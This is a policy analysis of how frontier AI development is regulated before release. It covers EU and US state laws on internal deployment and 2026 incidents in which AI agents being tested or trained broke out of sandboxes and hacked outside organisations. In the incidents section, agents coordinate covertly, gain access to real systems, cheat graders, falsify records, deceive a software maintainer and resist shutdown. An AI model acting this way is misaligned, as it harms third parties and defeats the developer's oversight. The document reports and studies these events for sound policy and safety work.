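The joint essay considerably narrows the dispute over coverage. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that alignment is unsolved and that tests will often fail to detect misaligned systems, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agreed that independent auditors should regularly evaluate the safety of frontier systems, both during training and at the end of it. These audits would give outsiders a role well before release, but would not by themselves let them stop anything.

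The two sides also agreed that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should look out for it. If a company automated its own research, *AI 2027* forecasts an explosion of new abilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside obstacles to slow progress. A footnote quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's admission that their "whole thesis might be wrong", which they consider more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. They also concede that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

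This leaves alignment as the main disagreement about safety. *AI 2027* treats alignment as extremely important to solve for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor call it helpful and put more trust in other controls.

### From more transparency to a halt

The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" and shares their support for transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. It denies that people worried about catastrophe want to ban open models while leaving the large companies alone. It expects those companies' models to become dangerous first and would focus on rules for the companies and agreements between countries.

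Even policies that both sides support can rest on different expectations. dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a public debate in May 2025 in which Kapoor and *AI 2027* author Eli Lifland both wanted more transparency about what models can do and more capacity in government. Kapoor expected monitoring AI to be a lasting job for people, while Lifland thought people would do it only briefly, until AI systems became better at monitoring each other.

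*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, rejects the "normal technology" label more firmly than the policy. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct because AI is so abnormal, which makes it more urgent for defenders to keep up with attackers. Her most concrete fear is that AI will help people design deadly pathogens. That could happen without a misaligned system or internal deployment, so it could be a reason to worry about survivability without being a reason to regulate what a company does internally before release.

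In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) finds that the normal-technology view fits much of the evidence. In May 2026, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed easy to automate. He then considers whether that view could be wrong, setting out the case that AI able to improve itself could develop abilities that strain the economy, the law and government. Employment figures can't rule this out, because they measure AI's effects on the economy so far, not what a model can do inside the company developing it.

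Christiano goes much further than transparency and wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, because he doesn't think they can keep the results from being stolen. If a company decided that a model was too dangerous to use, an adversary who had stolen the model or the methods behind it could carry on, and the company would be under pressure to do the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's statement that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks fixing the security would take at least some months, possibly 6 to 12. He admits that few people share his view.

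Under his proposal, companies could keep using AI but would stop training larger and smarter models. An essay addressed to animal-welfare campaigners, *the future will be weirder than that*, endorses a broader halt, in which civilisation stops building AI until people know how to make it safe. Christiano's pause on algorithms has an approximate end date because it depends on security work that companies already know how to begin. The broader halt would last until someone solved alignment, and nobody can say when that will be.

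## Which laws reach training and internal use

By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had laws that apply to frontier developers even before they release a model. These laws mostly require companies to assess risks, publish their safety procedures and report to officials. None requires a company to get government approval before starting a training run, and the state laws punish violations with fines rather than orders to stop.

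### Two studies of internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an April 2025 primer by Stix and colleagues, reported that internal deployment appeared to be ungoverned. It concentrated on two threats. In the first, a company unknowingly gives AI research to a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The system might replace some of the company's safety researchers, and it could gather resources while nobody was effectively checking its work. In the second, which doesn't require a misaligned system, a company whose research sped up sharply in private could gain enough power, without outsiders noticing, to disrupt democratic institutions. Better tests of the model would help with the first threat but do little about the second, which depends on what outsiders know.

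The primer makes five proposals, all addressed to companies:

- Test for scheming before using a system internally, and have controls ready in case the tests miss it.
- Decide who may use the most advanced internal systems, and for what.
- Set up a team and a board to oversee internal deployment.
- Tell selected staff and government agencies what the systems can do and how the company keeps them safe.
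- Prepare emergency plans with governments.

Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in return for this openness. They also reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public release. A regulator could perhaps have applied those texts to internal use, but only by winning an argument about what the word meant.

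Kwon and Casper went through four sets of rules in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a federal bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps:

- *Scope.* It is often unclear whether internal use counts as exempt research or as regulated deployment.
- *Timing.* The rules assume a product that changes from one version to the next. A company can retrain an internal model every day and keep connecting it to new tools, so an assessment from January may be out of date by March.
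- *Information.* Regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do.

The federal bill shows how the third gap can defeat an otherwise strong law. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill would also ban companies that did not cooperate from deploying models, but it defines deployment as letting a model out of the developer's custody. A company could therefore break the law for years with an internal model, and officials might learn of it only if an employee told them.

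Kwon and Casper analyse legal texts, so they show where a company could avoid oversight but not whether any has done so. Their paper also predates the Illinois law, which addresses part of the information gap.

### The European Union

The AI Act treats AI largely as a product. Its duties begin when a company places a model or system on the market or puts a system into service, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before then.

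Kwon and Casper interpret the Act to mean that internal use can end that exclusion. Article 3(11) counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service, which would cover a company that gives a coding system to its engineers in the EU. Article 2(6) exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that a company can't rely on this exemption when it uses AI to speed up work on its commercial models.

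The EU AI Act's provision on own use concerns AI systems, while its duties on catastrophic risk apply to general-purpose models, for which the Act mentions only placing on the market. Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Engineers can't do much with a model until it is connected to tools and company data, so most internal use would qualify. However, recitals help courts interpret EU law and don't create duties by themselves. Kwon and Casper accept that important boundaries remain untested.

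If the Act covers a model, and the model carries what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce that risk. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can comply. Signatories agree to assess risks over the model's whole life, including development, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. The Code therefore covers training more directly than a law that applies only from release. Under the Code, though, the developer defines its own levels of risk, decides what risk is acceptable, and judges whether a model has changed enough to need another assessment.

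Kwon and Casper say that regulators would mostly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures for a purely internal model, because the Code requires a detailed report on a model only when a company places it on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their use of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. A company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether it is.

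The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025. Kwon and Casper's account of these rules includes no requirement that a developer get the Commission's permission to train a model.

### California

The three state laws share a template, so their differences are easiest to see side by side.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties before release | Enforcer and largest fine | Start |
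|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers training models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports within 15 days | Attorney General; $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | The same, with incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
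| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows the other two | The same, with incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration and a yearly independent audit | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats a company as a "frontier developer" once it has started training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

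Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

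SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which settles the argument over that word. It deals with internal use separately, by requiring a company's framework to explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively", which, as Kwon and Casper point out, could refer to how long a company uses a model, how much it uses it, or how heavily it relies on the results. They suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as work the company depends on, or on a threshold that officials can measure, such as total computing power used. The first fits the risk better but would be harder for officials to verify.

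SB 53 comes closest to stopping a training run when a company's own framework commits it to pause training once a model reaches some level of danger. If the company breaks that commitment, the Attorney General can seek a fine. But the company decides whether to make the commitment, and it can change the framework later as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine is also small next to the cost of developing a leading system, so the fine alone would probably not make a company stop.

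Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly, but the law also allows "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The office receives the developer's conclusions, but SB 53 gives it no right to the test data behind them.

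SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm on the catastrophic scale. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have to report a model that secretly disabled its monitoring, even if no one had been hurt. But if a model escaped without deceiving anyone and did a few million dollars of damage to another company's computers, the law might not require the developer to report it.

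Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A programmer without those duties who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

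### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies much of SB 53 but allows less time for reporting incidents. Developers must send their internal-use summaries every three months unless the state agrees to a different schedule.

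In New York, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not have to describe any model. The requirement resembles a licence, but the act doesn't provide for officials to reject a statement because they think a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any fees it owes. The state can use the statements to identify which companies to ask about their models, which partly answers Kwon and Casper's complaint about information, but the provision doesn't let it decide what those companies may train.

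New York is preparing to enforce the law. It opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, will run the system, and a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit a week later, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT can also write rules that require more reporting or publication, without the state passing another law.

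Illinois went further on verification by requiring a yearly independent audit. SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as a first, with nothing comparable in California or New York. An auditor can check whether a company does what it tells officials it does. But the audit tests compliance with the company's own framework, so a company that makes weak promises could pass while using a dangerous model.

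Under Illinois's new law, large developers will send internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency and report critical incidents to both the agency and the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The law also protects whistleblowers, unlike New York's.

Two other California bills address who should check AI companies. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers that chose to apply. AB 1405, also from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither proposal would have required developers to seek permission before training a model.

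### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override, or pre-empt, all three state laws, and the Trump administration has pressed for this since late 2025. In March 2026 the White House proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The proposal would let states keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

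In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that made a similar division. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that states could still regulate how people use AI, but for three years they could not legislate on how companies build it. The draft would itself have regulated development by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Those fines could be much larger than any in the state laws if a developer ignored the rules.

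The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill would bar states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she had not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a version that keeps stricter state laws more likely to pass.

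None of this was law at the start of December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The federal regime for frontier models was voluntary. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their duties, the critics' description of American frontier development as ungoverned would become much more accurate.

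### An unreleased model that writes code

Suppose a large company in California trains a model above the 10^26 threshold and decides not to release it. From January to June 2028, the model writes most of the company's code, including the software that will train its successor. By then all the duties in the three state laws should apply, unless Congress has overridden them.

A medical regulator could do almost nothing about this, because there is no medical product. An aviation regulator would have reason to look only if the code ended up in an aircraft or in air traffic control equipment. A financial regulator might ask a bank how it manages the AI systems it buys, but no bank can buy this one. These regulators would probably not know the model existed.

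New York is a partial exception because DIGIT is part of the state's financial regulator. But DIGIT's authority over AI developers comes from the RAISE Act, not from the regulator's role in supervising banks. Legislators can give an existing regulator new powers to oversee frontier development, and New York chose to do that instead of creating a separate AI agency.

The frontier laws would require more:

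- *California.* The company would have to follow its framework's procedure for reviewing safeguards before extensive internal use. Six months of writing most of the company's code is extensive in any ordinary sense, though the company could argue about when it became so. It would send summaries of its risk assessments, but would not have to publish a report on the model, because no third party had received it.
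- *New York.* If the company developed or operated the model partly in the state, it would have to be registered and to file summaries there too. National Law Review says current guidance makes these due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The summary for April to June could therefore arrive as late as 30 July, after the six months were over.
- *Illinois.* The state's emergency management agency would receive summaries, and an independent auditor would check the company's compliance that year.
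- *European Union.* The AI Act might apply if the company also gave the system to engineers in, say, Dublin. If everyone who used it worked in California, the argument that the company had put it into service in the EU would be much weaker.

Crowell & Moring argues that the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. A company with a public chatbot would therefore find the laws hard to avoid. The argument applies less clearly to a model that only employees can use, especially in New York, where the law covers only models with some connection to the state.

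Suppose that in March the model starts disabling the company's monitoring and hiding what it has done. If the safety staff notice, and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, the company has 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois. If people are in imminent danger, California and New York also require the company to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Officials could warn other agencies, and an Attorney General could sue if the company had broken its framework. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials a specific power to make the company switch the model off. If the staff don't notice, the company has nothing to report and could honestly give a reassuring account in its next summary.

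If the same six months had ended in December 2026, the company would have owed summaries only to California, because the laws New York and Illinois had passed would not yet have taken effect.

### How far the critics' claim holds

The critics are right that sectoral regulation alone leaves frontier development ungoverned. Medical, aviation and financial regulators lack legal authority over what a developer does internally, so giving them more staff or stricter standards would not help.

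The claim that frontier development is ungoverned is much weaker when all existing law is considered. California already requires large developers to have procedures for internal use and to summarise their risk assessments for officials, and two more states will soon do the same. Ordinary law also applies to developers, including laws against hacking and the right of injured people to sue. The three state laws are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology programme than to the licences they oppose, because the laws consist largely of measures the two already support.

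The critics' remaining complaint is that governments depend on developers to tell them about a danger and then have little power to stop it. This matters a great deal if a model could do irreparable harm within days, because a company could meet its reporting deadline and the warning could still come too late. The problem is less serious when dangers develop over months, because officials could investigate, publicise their findings or ask legislators for new powers.

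There is also very little evidence yet of how well the laws work. California's first annual report on critical incidents is due from January 2027, and New York's from January 2028. Both reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, and the companies' summaries of internal-use risk will stay confidential.

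## Incidents during testing and training in 2026

Between April and September 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems, or tried to, while companies or a government body were training or testing them. Until then, the claim that a misaligned system could do decisive harm from inside its developer had rested mostly on argument. These incidents are the best evidence so far of how far an agent can get before release and how long people take to notice, but none did decisive harm, so they don't prove the claim.

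### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes with no direct internet access and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers with more safeguards. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI asked for their investigation but did not pay for it.

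The trouble began during training in May, when agents started leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. Some also got onto the internet through the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw both happen that month.

OpenAI had two more chances to stop the agents before the attack, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the service out, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it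 knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. The leaders handling the July response did not understand the importance of the message board, even though others at the company had already seen it.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took passwords and other credentials, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They went from access to one part of a server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company. By 19 July, agents had full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.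 OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Most of the agents on the board had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among the test's 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Many agents had already worked out the hidden answer by cheating. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the automatic grader to check how they got the answer, so they searched Hugging Face for information about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so breaking in could not have improved their scores.

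Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but took part because they thought it would help the group. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about damage. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. They had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

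### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents occurred in April.

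These models did not have to escape. An outside company, Irregular, ran the testing environment, and Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was live. Three models reacted differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- *Opus 4.7* attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data, which Anthropic considers the most serious damage.
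- *Mythos 5* uploaded malicious software to a public library of code, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run it had reasoned that the upload would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.
- *An internal research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

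Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, though even that model stopped only after it had broken in. A trend toward better behavior would be encouraging, but Anthropic accepts that three uncontrolled incidents are too few to establish one.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. It had given them internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to find out what the models could do at their most capable.

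According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond what the test allowed in 10 of the 122 runs, taking 19 separate actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. After someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm in the outside world.

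Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had also not told it to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. Agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI does not know when the agents understood that their actions were real.

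AISI was testing on the government's behalf, so rules that applied only to AI companies would not have covered this incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market in a safer form. A released model can still be dangerous in a test because testers turn off the protections that customers get.

### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring after July, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. The model had found a gap in a network filter and reached the live internet.

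The new monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the automatic shutdown system failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

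In August, OpenAI told responders to pause a run within 30 minutes of the most severe kind of alert unless they could show the alert was false. If the September alert was of that kind, OpenAI missed its deadline by well over an hour. The company then paused training a second time. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades the company made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

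### Who noticed, and which defences worked

The time between an agent's first harmful action and its discovery ranged from minutes to months.

| Incident | Stage | Who noticed, and when | What defences outside the tester did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's own test | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | Detected the break-in but did not prevent it |
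| Anthropic's three organisations | Test in a contractor's environment | Anthropic, up to three months later | The code library removed the malicious software after about an hour; the organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing |
| AISI | Government test | AISI's security team, within about three days | A maintainer refused the malicious code |
| 20 September | OpenAI training run | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes | None reported; OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm |

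Besides these four cases, Kapoor and Narayanan point to many other instances involving OpenAI agents that came to light in late August and September, including an attempt to upload malicious software to another code library.

Sectoral regulation did not help prevent or find any of the four incidents, because the agents were still being tested or trained. Laws against hacking applied, but they don't require developers to monitor tests.

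California's SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack as a critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests damage close to $1 billion. Agents falsified records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, but they did so to fool an automatic grader. It is debatable whether that counts as deceiving the developer to defeat its controls.

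Downstream defences did better than the critics' argument implies, though the results were mixed. In three of the incidents, these defences were tested because agents attacked the systems they protected. The maintainer in the AISI case stopped the worst attempt, but Hugging Face caught its intruders only after they had got deep into its systems. In Anthropic's case, one of the victims was a security company whose scanner had installed the malicious software to check it. AISI warns that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

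### Poor security or poor alignment

Security specialists have mostly blamed basic carelessness. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, points to missed warnings and gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of tests.

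OpenAI's findings strongly support this explanation. The company already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the July tests. When it later replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates how well the system would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had improved its monitors knowing what had happened. It still strongly suggests that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with tools it largely had.

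OpenAI found that ordinary product safeguards, namely ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software, could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic considers its own three incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, since it had told the models that everything they encountered was part of a simulation. A proper check of the internet connection might have prevented all three.

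But poor security explains only how the agents got out, not why they tried. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents recognised a limit and crossed it anyway. At AISI, there was no barrier to the internet that could have failed, and an agent still chose to deceive a stranger. OpenAI would also have needed more than "basic" security, because its agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers had known about.

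OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. People who see a failure of alignment attribute it to training, where OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards for breaking the rules. One agent, told to recreate a program without seeing the original, got hold of the original, copied it and received full credit. Over a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised sharing between them rose sharply.

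On this view, the problem should get worse as models improve. In July, OpenAI described a new model that could pursue a task for a long time. Earlier models had stopped at the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside it. In the ExploitGym runs, agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers therefore expect better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan write that safety researchers also worry that agents will learn to reason covertly. Monitors that depend on reading an agent's reasoning would then miss more.

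The evidence that misalignment grows with capability is weaker than the evidence that training caused it. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, so greater ability alone can't explain its behaviour. Anthropic's newest model behaved better than its older ones. Misalignment also doesn't easily explain the hundredfold drop, because a model with settled bad aims should not improve so much when given different instructions and software.

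The agents also did not appear to want power for its own sake. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found little evidence that its agents were trying to fool human reviewers. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. They were still trying to get a better test score, but in doing so they gained a good deal of power over other people's computers.

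The two explanations are compatible, and the September escape fits both. OpenAI left a gap in a filter, which is an ordinary security mistake, and a model in training found the gap and used it. If carelessness was the main cause, companies can fix most of the problem with methods they already know. But if training keeps producing agents that look for ways out, each new generation will need better barriers, and a company may not learn that its barriers are too weak until an agent gets through.

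### What Kapoor and Narayanan concede

Kapoor and Narayanan published their response on 14 September, six days before the escape from OpenAI's training run. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and with safety researchers that new technical and policy measures are urgently needed to prevent such incidents.

They also revise their earlier position. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how unevenly AI improves, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could become good at particular things, such as cyberattacks.

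The admission about precautions weakens the original argument most. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected organisations to control unreliable systems tightly, partly because poorly controlled AI is bad for business. OpenAI knew as much about the dangers of its own agents as anyone did, yet its staff let a test continue after linking it to suspicious activity on the company's network. If a leading AI developer can do this, it is hard to keep expecting tight control from organisations that know less about AI.

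Their view of the cause has changed much less, and they still regard the incidents as primarily a security problem. They reject what they see as an assumption among safety researchers that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic because it could create an endless list of risks. They would rather identify particular risks and defend against each one. They think defending against cyberattacks is now urgent because agents can carry them out without human help, and they want similar investment in defences against biological and military risks.

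They also think that additional money and effort would do more good in control than in alignment. Control means limiting and monitoring what an agent can do, whatever its aims. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's replay largely supports this. They still consider control an unsolved problem, and they want research into controlling more capable agents, practical tools based on what researchers already know, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. They are cautiously optimistic that, with this investment, control can keep up with capability.

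The September escape tests that optimism, because OpenAI had by then invested heavily in control. Its monitoring was fast and a person responded within minutes, but the company could not stop the run promptly. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that good tools are not enough without an organisation that can use them. It gives less reason to expect that control will keep pace, since the company had been working on this problem for two months.

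Their preference for control also depends on monitors being able to read in a model's reasoning what it is doing, and this may not last. In July the agents' reasoning described what they were doing, including their plans to cheat. If later models reveal less, companies will have to rely more on barriers or on the models' own aims, and the case for investing next in alignment will be stronger.

Kapoor and Narayanan's policy proposals follow from the admission about precautions. They want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how these companies organise themselves, which they describe as a key way to "pace the frontier", a phrase from Amodei's call to slow AI development.

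Kapoor and Narayanan thus concede a large part of the coverage complaint. They now accept that serious risks arise before release and that developers won't reliably guard against them unprompted. If both are true, rules that begin with a product or a use can't be enough. Standards for a company's organisation would apply while it trains and tests its models, so in practice they would regulate frontier development. They would also go further than the audits and transparency that Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted in Asterisk, because they would cover how the company runs its tests as well as what it tells outsiders.

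The July attack suggests such standards could be useful. A standard might have required the late-May observations to reach the people handling security, or given someone clear authority to halt the test on 27 June. A licence to train the model might have done neither, because the officials granting it would have had to foresee a message board that OpenAI had not expected.

Kapoor and Narayanan's concession doesn't extend to the claim that an agent escaping from a developer is likely to do decisive harm, which is the premise that makes the complaint urgent. They can still doubt that premise after the incidents so far, because the damage in each was limited. Human intervention was only part of the reason, since one of Anthropic's models stopped on its own and an automated system removed the malicious software that another had uploaded. How far their standards would close the gap also depends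 on whether the standards are binding. A company that ignored its own alerts during a rushed week could ignore a voluntary standard too, and it would face liability only after an agent had done the damage.

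## Does slow adoption limit progress inside laboratories?

Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that serious risks can arise before a company releases a model. Much of their earlier confidence came from the argument that if AI takes decades to change hospitals, courts and factories, governments have decades to adapt. Critics reply that research inside an AI company doesn't have to wait for those institutions to adopt AI. Whether the critics are right depends on what slow adoption slows down and how much AI systems can speed up the work of building their successors.

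### Methods, applications and adoption

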